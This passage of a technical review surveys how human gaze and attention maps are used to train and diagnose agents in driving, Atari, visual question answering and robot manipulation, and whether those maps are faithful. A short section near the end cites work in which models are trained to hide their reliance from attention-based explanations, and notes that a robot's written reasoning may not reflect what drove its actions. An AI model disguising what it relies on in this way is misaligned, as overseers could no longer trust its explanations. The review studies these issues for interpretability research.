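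Those 11 drivers had looked at the motorcycle for about as long as they looked at motorcycles they did report. But they made more head movements afterwards, and pulled out an average of 2.2 seconds after their last look at it, compared with 1.0 second when they remembered the motorcycle. Robbins and colleagues therefore suspect that later glances interfered with short-term memory. The gaze map in such a recording would correctly mark the motorcycle for an imitating agent, but the recorded action might not depend on the motorcycle. The experiment doesn't show whether it did, because the drivers may have judged the gap while looking and forgotten the motorcycle afterwards.

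There is good evidence that people can use visual information without looking directly at its source. Vater and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying. Drivers use road markings at the edge of their vision to stay in their lane. When obstacles suddenly appeared in their path, walkers in one experiment avoided them without looking down. But while drivers in a simulator could notice from the corner of their eye that a road sign had changed, they had to look at it to identify it. A gaze map may therefore be most likely to omit features whose rough position or movement is all a person needs, such as lane markings or the paddle in Breakout.

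In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (2024), Biswas, Gupta and colleagues measured how often gaze and awareness differ. Twenty people drove in virtual reality and pressed a button whenever they noticed a new vehicle or pedestrian. The researchers then tested the rule that drivers are aware of an object if they have looked at it in the last ten seconds. The rule was right in 46.9% of cases, whereas always answering "unaware" would have been right in 53.0%.

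The rule had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.54. If these figures refer to the objects that drivers had noticed, drivers had not reported 59% of the objects they looked at, and had not recently looked at 46% of those they reported. Some of the errors may have occurred because drivers forgot to press a button. Awareness also differs from relevance, because a driver can notice a car that does not affect the decision. Gaze was still informative in context, since a network given the gaze history and the positions of the objects was right in 72.3% of cases.

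### Agents that become more human-like

Guo and colleagues studied agents that learned without any human data. They trained 540 agents on six Atari games (Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest) with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play. They used a gaze-prediction network to make a map of where a human was predicted to look in each frame, and made the agent's saliency map by blurring small areas of the frame, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. Agents that differed only in their random starting point had very similar saliency maps, with an average correlation of 0.924.

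The correlation between the agents' maps and the human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. It was above zero before training because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous parts of an image. Guo and colleagues also compared similarity with game score at ten points during training. The two rose together, with an average correlation of 0.813 when they measured similarity by correlation and 0.790 when they used KL divergence. These averages cover five games, because the agents never scored in Montezuma's Revenge.

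The result supports the idea that people look at things that matter, since reward alone moved the agents' attention towards the same things. Similarity to a map of moving objects correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.404, and similarity to a map of conspicuous colours and edges tended to fall as scores rose. However, anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with the score, so these correlations don't show that human-like attention made the agents play better.

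Comparing finished agents avoids that problem. Across six other algorithms, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.631, ranging from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.298 in Frostbite, where it could be due to chance. Frostbite was also the exception when Guo and colleagues repeated the training analysis with frames and fixations from human players.

Even after training, the correlation between the human and agent maps was only 0.320, which means that the human map accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the agent's map. Part of the gap may come from errors in the predicted human maps, but the agents also attended to more places than people did.

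*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) found that attention can become more human-like without improving performance. The researchers trained vision-language models to answer questions about charts and other images, and measured in bits per fixation how well each model's attention matched human gaze. One version, Gaze-All, had a closer match than another (1.04 against 0.84) but answered fewer questions correctly. When the researchers shuffled the gaze recordings between examples, the match fell to 0.01, but accuracy was nearly the same as Gaze-All's (55.8% against 55.9%).

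### The lives counter and the oxygen bar

Some of the clearest mismatches appeared when Guo and colleagues changed how far ahead the agents planned. A reinforcement learning agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The table shows how this discounting affects the value of a future point if the agent makes 60 decisions a second, one per frame, and where the Breakout agents attended.

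| $\gamma$ | Value of a point one second away | Value of a point one minute away | Main focus in Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0% | The ball |
| 0.99 | 55% | 0% | The ball and the lives counter |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 70% | The lives counter |

(One caption in the paper describes the agents as watching the score. Breakout shows the score and the lives next to each other, so blurring one may affect the other.)

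Human players rarely look at the lives counter. Guo and colleagues explain that people remember such information and check it only occasionally. The same applies to the oxygen bar in Seaquest, which matters even when players aren't looking at it because a submarine that runs out of oxygen loses a life. Agents with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 or more did attend to the bar.

Yet making agents less far-sighted, by lowering $\gamma$ from the usual 0.99 to 0.9, raised their scores by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Seaquest, it also made their attention more human-like. Guo and colleagues suggest that slightly short-sighted agents focus on the most urgent threats, such as an enemy approaching from the left.

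Human-like attention may not have caused the gain, because $\gamma$ changes what the agent learns to value as well as what it attends to. In Seaquest, attention was most human-like at $\gamma = 0.5$, but the reported gain in score was at $\gamma = 0.9$.

One of the failures in the same study suggests another explanation. The agent attended to its empty oxygen bar but did not refill in time. The human map for that frame was also on the bar, so people do look at it when it becomes urgent. An agent that has learned to surface needs the bar to know when to do so, but watching it is useless to an agent that has not, and may distract it from enemies. Where an agent should attend therefore depends partly on what it has already learned to do.

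### Using the mismatch to diagnose failures

An agent can lose a life because it did not attend to a danger, or because it attended to the danger and chose the wrong action. Guo and colleagues used human attention to distinguish the two. They collected 100 frames from just before the agents lost a life in each game, leaving out Freeway because the agents played it almost perfectly. They suspected a failure of perception if the agent's attention map was less like the human map than in ordinary frames, and a bad policy if it was more like the human map.

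The agent's attention became less similar to human attention in Montezuma's Revenge, where in one frame the agent attended to the bottom of a ladder instead of its own character and the enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, similarity rose. The agent attended to both Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into the ghost. Both patterns occurred in Breakout, where the agent sometimes ignored the ball and sometimes attended to it but failed to reach it.

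The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Showing the Montezuma agent where people look might help it, but the Ms. Pac-Man agent already attends to the ghost and has to learn to run away from it.

Guo and colleagues also tested the agents on frames from late stages of the games that only the human players had reached. The similarity between human and agent attention fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, where new objects appear. In one frame, the human attended to an unfamiliar fire beacon, while the agent attended to a familiar skull. Similarity did not fall in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the later stages have more objects, and faster ones, but no new kinds.

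These diagnoses are plausible but not conclusive. Just before Pac-Man loses a life, a ghost is usually right beside him, so both maps may highlight the same small area even if the agent has not learned that the ghost is dangerous. The Montezuma agents never scored, so their ordinary frames are not examples of good play. The predicted human maps may also be less accurate in losing positions. Guo and colleagues suggest using mismatches to find frames that warrant closer testing or a person's help.

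Similarity can also be misleading when researchers add up attention over time. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an Atari agent that sees one patch of the screen at a time and chooses where to look next. Its combined attention map for the early part of a game was close to the human one, but its sequence of looks was not. In one Asterix scene, the agent's character was at the top left while the agent looked at an empty area in the middle right. It regularly missed approaching enemies, and in Seaquest it scored 20 points, compared with 156 for a non-expert human. Lorenz and colleagues point out that people also have peripheral vision and look where something is about to happen.

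### Equal scores with different weaknesses

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) diagnose agents without a human attention map. They label the objects in a fixed set of frames and calculate how much of the agent's saliency falls on each one. They repeat this throughout training to see how attention changes, then alter the game to test whether the agent depends on the objects it attends to.

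Beylier and colleagues compared ten Breakout agents from each of four algorithms. All the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before they began to play noticeably better. This fits Guo and colleagues' suggestion that human attention could be most useful early in training. Later, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN returned about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while those trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, gave the bricks about 20%. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

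QR-DQN scored about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO, so nothing in the scores suggested a problem. But when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four.

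A comparison with human gaze might also have flagged the bricks, since players mostly watch the ball. But it would have flagged the lives counter too, which people have good reason not to look at often. Changing the colour of the bricks shows that the mismatch over the bricks is a weakness.

Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no points. The agents still gave it some attention, and a behavioural test again confirmed that this affected their play. When they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the worthless one.

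### Which mismatches more gaze data could fix

More recordings help if where people look differs by accident, but not if all experts leave out the same thing. If one driver looks at a billboard and 49 others in the same situation ignore it, the billboard gets at most 2% of the average map. But if Seaquest players look at the oxygen bar 3% of the time, more recordings don't raise the bar's share. They only make the estimate more precise, from 3% give or take about 1.7 percentage points with 100 independent looks to 3% give or take 0.17 with 10,000.

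| Cause of the mismatch | Example | Would more gaze data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A player remembers the oxygen level | Partly, if the map covers a longer period |
| Peripheral vision | A driver follows lane markings without looking at them | No |
| Distraction | A billboard catches a driver's eye | Yes, unless it distracts most drivers |
| Habit | A routine check to the right lands on a cyclist | Partly, if the target varies between recordings |
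| Time horizon | A far-sighted agent watches the lives counter | No |
| Different sensors or body | A robot measures the angles of its joints | No |

Memory is a particular problem because people and agents often remember different amounts. A player can look at the oxygen bar once and remember the level, but an agent that receives only the last few frames has to read the bar again each time. A gaze map that covers a longer period would include more of what the player remembers, but also more that is no longer relevant. In the awareness study by Biswas and colleagues, the network's accuracy was 72.2% with ten seconds of gaze history, compared with 64.8% with five seconds and 69.3% with twenty.

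More recordings can correct for a habit only when its target varies. Over many crossings, a driver's eyes will happen to land on different cyclists and parked cars, while the direction of the check stays the same. But if drivers always check a side road from which no traffic can come, more recordings will make that useless check look more important.

A difference in time horizon comes from the agent's objective, so fixing it requires changing $\gamma$ or the reward. More gaze data would not help, because it would only confirm that people seldom look at the lives counter.

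Differences between human and agent sensors are harder to deal with because a gaze map can't represent information that isn't in the image. Beylier and colleagues studied a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a screen. The agent received camera images and measurements of its own body, such as joint angles. The buttons never moved, so it could learn where they were and rely mostly on the body measurements. When the researchers moved the buttons at random during training, agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons but scored much worse, at −4.5 against 76.4, because the task was harder. Training the agent with fixed buttons to look at them might have made it more human-like without giving it any information it needed.

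Where gaze data can't help, researchers can block a person's view and see whether they can still do the task. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* explains that such experiments have mainly studied when drivers don't need to see, whereas eye-tracking studies have recorded what drivers looked at, with little regard for whether they needed to see it. Only a handful of studies have combined the two methods. Hiding one part of the scene at a time could show which parts a driver needs to see, such as a cyclist or the lane markings.

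Researchers can also infer attention from how people play, as *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for Atari games. Its maps of human attention agreed with predicted gaze better than maps derived from agents did, with average scores of 3.26 and 2.49 on a scale where the baseline is 1. In principle, such maps could include a paddle that players use without looking at it. But agreement with gaze can't show whether they do, because including the paddle would lower the agreement.

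A person can also directly select what matters. For *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) wanted training data that connected parts of a traffic scene to the driving decision, which gaze alone does not do. Software picked out risky scenes and likely objects, then an annotator chose the object that best explained the decision and marked its position. The resulting system names the object, points to it in the image and then plans the car's path for the next four seconds. It planned better than a version that reasoned only in words, although the annotations covered only a small part of the training scenes. An annotator can leave out the departing cyclist. Because the system still receives the whole image, it can use lane markings that nobody marked.

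## Does the benefit come from the human information?

An agent trained with a human attention map can improve for reasons unrelated to where the human looked. A large network can memorize chance patterns in its training data, and almost any extra term in the loss makes this harder, an effect called regularization. If the gain comes only from regularization, a random map should produce it too, and eye tracking would be unnecessary. The Atari comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this, since OREO, which hides objects at random and uses no gaze, matched GABRIL's average gain in the normal games.

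### Swapping the map

Researchers can test this by keeping the method and replacing the human information with something else.

| Replacement | What an equally large gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random map | Any target will do |
| Inverted map, high where the human's is low | The loss helps even when it points to the wrong places |
| Uniform map, equal everywhere | Spreading attention evenly is enough |
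| Centred map | Only people's habit of looking near the middle matters |
| Human map from a different image | Only the typical places and shape of human gaze matter |
| Equally large network without gaze | The gain comes from the extra parameters |

### Random maps in question answering

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a photograph. The false cue is in the question. Wu and Mooney (2019) point out in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that about 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A network can therefore often be right without using the photograph. A test called VQA-CP exposes this reliance on the question by changing how common each answer is between training and testing.

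Two methods used human attention to try to break the habit. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps from people who saw a question with a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. HINT ranks the objects in the photograph by how strongly the human map covers them. It also ranks them by their importance to the network, measured by how much a small change in an object's features would change the score of the right answer. For each pair of objects that the two rankings order differently, the loss grows by the difference between their importance values. Suppose the question is about the colour of some bananas, and the human map ranks the bananas above the market stand. If the network gives the bananas an importance of 0.2 and the stand 0.5, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

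Wu and Mooney's method, SCR, needs only a list of relevant objects. It penalizes the network if an unlisted object affects the right answer more than the most influential listed one does. It also acts on wrong answers that the network ranks above the right one. If the network calls a bathroom a "bedroom", the more common room in the training data, SCR reduces the sink's influence on "bedroom" relative to its influence on "bathroom".

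The network without either method answered 40.1% of the VQA-CP test questions correctly, and each method raised that by 8 to 10 percentage points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then repeated the training with deliberately wrong maps. For the inverted maps, they subtracted each human importance score from one. For the random maps, they drew every score at random, either once or again on each pass through the data.

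| Source of the importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the differences within each column are well within what chance would produce. (The human information for SCR came from people's written explanations of their answers.) The human maps did change which questions HINT got right, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Two networks were counted as agreeing on a question when both were right or both were wrong. The three versions of HINT with useless maps agreed with one another on 94% to 97% of the questions, and with the version with human maps on 90% to 92%.

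Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT and SCR work by making the network rely less on how common each answer is. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9% with human maps, and to about 72% with random maps. Relying less on answer frequency should reduce test accuracy on another dataset, VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and testing. HINT and SCR both reduced it, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

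If disturbing the network is enough, a disturbance without any map should work too. Shrestha and colleagues added a term that penalizes every score above zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9%.

It isn't obvious why this penalty works. Suppose an answer is correct for a share $q$ of the questions that look alike to the network, and the network gives it a score $p$. With the extra term, the loss for that answer is

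$$-q\ln p - (2-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = q/2$, whereas ordinary training leads to $p = q$. The penalty therefore halves all the scores, and the highest one stays the highest. The benefit must come from what happens to the network on the way there, perhaps because the penalty weakens its strongest habits first.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a network that really used the image would improve on the training questions as well as the test questions. This is much weaker evidence than the results with random maps, because a network can learn to use the image properly and still lose training accuracy. When a photograph is unclear, guessing "tennis" is right about 40% of the time in training, so a network that gives up this guess may get fewer training questions right.

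The human maps did move the networks slightly towards the right objects, but without making them more accurate. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the object with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. This was true more often with human-based targets than with inverted or random ones, but still for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

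### More accurate targets

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that a different method can make better use of the annotations. It trains the network to answer correctly from the important objects alone and to give uncertain predictions from the unimportant ones alone. It also keeps the estimated importance of unimportant objects low and matches the network's importance scores to the annotated ones. The table shows accuracy on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

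| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding objects at random | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With random annotations, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. With real annotations, it improved accuracy even on test questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data, so its gain can't come from forgetting common answers. HINT and SCR showed no significant gain in these tests. Ying and colleagues chose among their trained networks by accuracy on questions with the training frequencies, which may have removed the advantage of forgetting common answers.

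The rival explanation still accounts for part of the result. On CLEVR-XAI, hiding objects at random produced about a third of VisFIS's gain without any annotations. Random annotations are also bound to do harm in this method, because they often mark the one object that contains the answer as unimportant, and the network is then trained to give low-confidence answers when shown that object.

Only VQA-HAT contains maps of human attention. The targets for CLEVR-XAI come from the program that drew its artificial scenes, and those for GQA come from lists of the objects each question refers to. Both identify the relevant objects more exactly than a person's attention would, and VQA-HAT had the smallest of the three gains.

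Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that even good annotations are often degraded by the time they reach the network. These networks receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the photograph, and the detector misses or misidentifies many objects. Only 30% of the GQA training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Software then marks a detected object as relevant if it overlaps the annotated place, regardless of how the detector labeled it. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, more than half of them irrelevant.

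They added the missing information to the training data and marked only objects that matched the annotation in both content and location. They then tested the networks on questions with changed frequencies and complete visual information. VisFIS's gain over a network trained on the same data without it rose from 1.7 points to 6.3, and HINT went from a drop of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. Training with a loss on the attention weights, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found ineffective against language habits, went from a drop of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.6.

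Reich and Schultz did not test random maps, but one of their comparisons changes only the accuracy of the targets. With the same corrected training data, VisFIS reached 66.4% accuracy when the targets marked objects by location alone and 68.8% when they marked them by location and content. Accuracy with the attention loss rose from 64.0% to 66.2%. A pure regularization effect would not obviously grow as the targets become more accurate. On VQA-HAT, however, the same corrections brought no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz could not say why, because that dataset's questions are vaguer and its images have labels for only 80 kinds of object, against 1,702 in GQA.

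### Five targets for a robot

Pani and colleagues made a similar comparison with GazeAct. They trained policies for six of their robot tasks with the same attention loss but different target maps. These included maps of predicted gaze from a published network that estimates where people look in first-person video.

| Target map | Average success | Tasks improved, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | – |
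| Uniform | 49.5% | 0 |
| Centred | 55.5% | 1 |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% | 6 |
| Real gaze | 73.5% | 6 |

Real gaze gave the best result on every task, while the uniform and centred maps mostly made the robot worse than no map. This is clear evidence that the choice of target matters. If each policy ran 100 times per task, as in the main experiment, the 6.3-point gap between real and predicted gaze is larger than chance variation between trials would normally produce, but it could still reflect differences between training runs.

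However, the uniform map penalizes the policy for concentrating its attention, which gaze is supposed to encourage, so it is not a neutral control. Suppose a policy gives 90% of its attention to ten of 256 patches, which cover the cup and the plate, and spreads the rest evenly. Its KL divergence from the uniform map is about 2.05, whereas a policy that attends equally to all patches has a divergence of zero.

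Pani and colleagues did not try random maps. Their loss changes the score of each patch in proportion to $S_i - G_i$, the agent's share of attention minus the target's. If a new random map replaces the target at every step, the values of $G_i$ average out to the same number for every patch. Over many steps, random maps should therefore pull attention in the same direction as the uniform map, which lowered success by ten points.

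The same reasoning applies to human maps from the wrong images, which on average pull attention towards the average gaze map. If operators mostly look near the middle of the screen, the centred map is a rough substitute for that control. The average gaze map for each task would be a better substitute, because if a cup always stands on the left, the policy could learn to attend to the left. Pani and colleagues did not test this either. The policy may not need gaze matched to each image, since in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, models trained with shuffled gaze recordings answered about as many questions correctly as those trained with matched ones.

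The measured benefit of real gaze may also be too low. Some of the targets were centred maps, which the system used whenever it could not transfer a gaze point to another camera. Centred maps on their own did harm, so better transfer might increase the benefit of real gaze.

### Motion maps and a second pathway

Saran and colleagues ran two controls in Atari games alongside CGL, their attention loss. One was a modified version of AGIL, which adds a second pathway to the network for the gaze-masked image. They gave both pathways the ordinary image, so the network was the same size as AGIL's but received no gaze information.

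| Average gain over behavioural cloning | 15 minutes of demonstrations | 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two pathways, no gaze | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| AGIL | 10.1% | 52.3% |
| CGL | 95.1% | 86.2% |

With 300 minutes, the larger network alone achieved more than half of AGIL's average gain. AGIL beat the network without gaze in only nine of the 20 games, lost in ten and tied in one. With 15 minutes, it won ten and lost nine. AGIL's higher averages therefore come from a few games with large percentage gains, such as Venture, where its score rose by 350% with 300 minutes. CGL does not need the second pathway, so network size can't explain its gains.

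The other control replaced the gaze maps in CGL with motion maps, which are computed from the recording and show how much each part of the screen changed over the last four frames. Saran and colleagues tested them with BCO, the method that learns from recordings of the screen without the player's actions. With 15 minutes of demonstrations, motion maps raised scores by an average of 134% and gaze maps by 161%. With 300 minutes, the gains were 213% and 344%. They concluded that gaze contains useful information beyond motion.

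Most of that advantage comes from Centipede, where gaze maps raised the score by 4,460% and motion maps by 1,894% with 300 minutes of data. Without this game, the average gains are 101% for gaze and 108% for motion with 300 minutes of data, and 121% and 112% with 15 minutes.

Some of the other gains may have little to do with either map. With 300 minutes, gaze and motion gave exactly the same positive average score in six games. In four of these, the score did not vary over 30 episodes. In Name This Game, for example, both agents scored 2,770 every time. The most likely explanation is that the agents had learned a fixed routine and hardly responded to the screen. The experiment shows that a target made from the recording itself can do about as well as gaze in many games, but not that either kind of map taught these agents where to attend.

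### Why the results disagree

The argument about averages implies that redrawn random maps would have harmed GazeAct's robots, yet such maps helped HINT as much as human maps did. The most likely reason for the difference is HINT's test, VQA-CP, on which anything that weakens a network's knowledge of common answers raises accuracy. Forgetting alone could add eight points. GazeAct's robots gained just as much in familiar scenes as in changed ones, and forgetting the demonstrations would not have helped them in familiar scenes.

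The tasks also differ. A network can answer many questions about a photograph without using it, and it starts with a strong tendency to do so, which a disturbance can disrupt. A robot has to locate a cup to pick it up, so a loss that draws attention away from the cup is harmful immediately.

The strength of the loss also affects whether human information helps. HINT lowered training accuracy by ten points, which indicates that its loss interfered heavily with training. When Pani and colleagues strengthened their gaze loss, real gaze stopped helping and eventually did harm. A strong loss can disrupt training enough to outweigh the benefit of good information.

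The studies differ most in the quality of their human information. VisFIS had precise targets on CLEVR-XAI, where its gain was largest. On GQA it marked objects only by location, and accuracy rose when Reich and Schultz made those targets more precise. HINT had human maps for about 6% of the data and passed them through an unreliable object detector. GazeAct had the operator's own gaze for every demonstration, measured on the image the operator was using at the time.

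### Replacing the trainer with a machine

The controls show that correct targets can help, but these need not come from a person. Wu and Mooney tried an early automatic version of SCR, which picked out objects whose names resembled the nouns in the question and answer. It reached 48.5% on VQA-CP, compared with 49.1% using human attention maps and 49.5% using written explanations. However, random scores did equally well with the same method, so these similar accuracies don't show that the automatic targets are a good substitute for human ones.

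Pani and Yang's experiments from March 2026 provide better evidence because their controls did not produce the same benefit. Their target maps came from the same kind of gaze predictor that Pani and colleagues later compared with real gaze. These maps raised average success on the bowl-finding tasks of LIBERO-Spatial from 85.9% to 95.5%. Pani and Yang also tried a uniform map, an older single-image predictor called DeepGaze, and a version of their own predictor trained further on real gaze from people watching the simulated tasks.

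| Target map | All ten bowl locations | Bowl next to the plate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 50.0% |
| Uniform | 57.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepGaze | 86.3% | 55.0% |
| Predicted gaze | 95.5% | 100% |
| Predicted gaze, with further training on viewers' gaze | 94.8% | 100% |

DeepGaze is a stricter control than the uniform map. Like the human maps, its maps depend on the image and concentrate on a few places, but they reflect where people look in a still picture rather than during a task. They brought almost no benefit, so a sharp map of eye-catching places is not enough.

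A single bowl location accounts for about half of the average gain. When the bowl stood next to the plate, predicted gaze doubled the success rate. Even the uniform map raised it by 20 points there, though it lowered success everywhere else. The policy without gaze may have learned something unusually bad for that location, which many kinds of interference would have corrected. Over the other nine locations, predicted gaze raised success from 89.9% to 95.0%. The method also helped on a real robot, where, for example, success at placing a cube on a plate rose from 32% to 44%.

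The further training on viewers' gaze brought no improvement. One reason is that the predictions were already close to the viewers' gaze. The 32 patches predicted to be watched most included about 26 of the viewers' own top 32, whereas two random selections of 32 from the 256 patches would share four on average. Two other reasons are that the viewers watched the tasks without performing them, and that success was already near its ceiling. In GazeAct, where the operators' own gaze was available, real gaze clearly outperformed predicted gaze, though predicted gaze still produced 7.7 points of the 14-point gain without an eye tracker.

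Predicted gaze contains some human information, since the network learned from recordings of people's eyes. But part of its benefit may come from the robot demonstrations. The predictor processes a series of frames, and Pani and Yang average its maps over frames before and after the current one. If the arm reaches for the barbecue sauce in the next second, those frames show which bottle matters, even though the predictor never reads the instruction. A program could mark the same place by finding where the gripper next closes and projecting that point back into the earlier images. Comparing such a map with gaze would show whether gaze adds any information beyond the arm's movement.

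Other systems work without recorded gaze. *AutoFocus-IL* gets its maps from a vision-language model, and Biswas and colleagues' driving network scored highest with program-simulated gaze, though the demonstrations also differed. Reinforcement learning can work without target maps. Guo and colleagues' Atari agents developed more human-like attention from reward alone, but the CR-Eyes agent still missed approaching enemies, and EyeRobot 2.0 needed a person to list the relevant objects.

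A machine is most likely to be an adequate substitute for human guidance when the instruction or the recorded movement already identifies the relevant object. It has less information when the choice depends on the trainer. For example, when Seaquest shows two identical enemies, a predictor trained on other moments can only mark both, while the player's gaze can single one out.

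## Does an agent use what its attention map highlights?

Researchers often illustrate the effect of training with side-by-side attention maps, whether the target map comes from a person or a machine. In an example from Pani and Yang, a robot has to pick up a white plate. The policy spreads its attention across the scene when trained without the gaze loss, but focuses mostly on the plate and its immediate surroundings when trained with it. Pani and Yang argue that such maps make a robot easier to interpret and to trust.

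The maps show that the agent's attention has come to resemble a person's, which Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) call alignment in *CAMAL*. Trusting the robot also requires what they call faithfulness, meaning that it bases its decisions on what the person looked at. An agent can have one without the other, much as question-answering networks often gave the right answer while relying on the wrong object.

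### The case for human-like maps

There are good reasons to expect alignment to help with faithfulness. Attention weights are part of the computation, so changing them can change the output. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested this in vision-language models by changing only how a model distributed its attention over the image while it answered, keeping the total attention to the image the same. The answers changed. The test used questions that the models had got right only with an extra stage of internal visual reasoning. Without that stage, even an ideal distribution of attention recovered only 49% to 60% of them, so attention explained only part of the stage's benefit.

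Pani and Yang's policies were also somewhat more robust to poor visual conditions when trained with the gaze loss. On LIBERO-Spatial, changed lighting lowered success by 6.4 points with the gaze loss and by 8.7 without it, although camera noise harmed both policies about equally. These disturbances affect the whole image, so they don't show which objects a policy uses.

Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness directly in image classifiers. They trained some networks to attend within accurate outlines of the object, and others to attend to rough regions supplied by a pretrained vision-language model. They then deleted pixels from test images, starting with those ranked highest in each network's own attention map, and measured the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller for the networks trained with outlines, because their confidence fell faster. When they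 instead added pixels to a black image in the same order, the area was 35% larger for the networks trained with outlines.

The maps therefore showed more accurately what their own networks relied on. It is less clear that the networks had changed what they relied on, because deleting the animal from a picture would probably hurt any animal classifier. Deleting the same pixels for both kinds of network would settle this. Accuracy hardly varied with the maps. For one network trained to recognize breeds of cats and dogs, the overlap between its map and the animal was 73% with outlines and 5% with the rough regions, while accuracy was 90.6% and 91.5%, respectively.

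Hundal and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents in four scenarios of the shooting game Doom. These agents' maps matched the object outlines better than ordinary agents' maps did, but their scores did not improve reliably. The researchers left out the deletion test because an agent's output may depend on future states. They also computed the maps from the agent's estimate of future reward, so even a faithful map would show what the agent uses to judge its situation, which might differ from what it uses to choose its next move.

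### Two patches and a lamp

In a transformer, an attention map can match a person's perfectly while the agent relies on something the person ignored. Suppose a robot's image has two patches, one with a cup and one with a lamp that happened to be on whenever the demonstrator closed the gripper. The cup's patch carries the number 2, and the lamp's patch carries 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off.

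An earlier layer updates the cup patch by combining 90% of its own number with 10% of the lamp's. The final layer then gives all its attention to the cup patch, so its output is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9 \quad\text{(lamp on)}, \qquad 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8 \quad\text{(lamp off)}.$$

If the robot closes its gripper whenever the output is above 1.85, then whether it closes depends on the lamp. Yet the final layer's attention is (1, 0), all on the cup, in both cases. A person who looked only at the cup would produce the same map, so the gaze loss would be zero and would not correct the robot's dependence on the lamp.

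In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mixing between words and image patches in $\pi_{0.5}$, the policy used in GazeAct. In the simulated LIBERO-Goal tasks, the robot sees the same objects with different instructions, so it needs the instruction to succeed. It normally succeeded in 96.0% of trials. It still succeeded in 96.5% when the researchers blocked the part of the network that produces movements from attending to any of the words, but in only 11.5% when they instead blocked the earlier exchange between the words and the image patches. The instruction had evidently reached the movements through the image patches. In the first test, a map of the last step would have given no weight to the words, even though they determined the task.

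Information also moves between the patches of a single image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that the place where a vision transformer's internal feature was active was a poor guide to the part of the image that caused it. Starting from a blank image, the researchers restored patches one by one. The feature came back much faster when they began with the patches that had the largest causal effect than with those where it had been most active.

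Pani and Yang's gaze loss trains the attention from a summary of the instruction to the image. But the part of the policy that produces movements has its own attention to the same patches, which the loss influences only indirectly. Behaviour can also change without a visible change in attention. *STAR* (2026) altered a VLA policy's internal activations while it ran, and the policy's attention maps and the share of attention on the task's object stayed almost the same.

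*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can train a language model to give little attention to words it still relies on. A robot's written reasoning raises a similar problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out that the reasoning can improve performance without reflecting what produced the action.

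### When the network changes and the map does not

A saliency map made by blurring parts of the image would highlight the lamp, because blurring the lamp changes the action no matter which layer carries the information. Some other saliency methods produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what the network learned.

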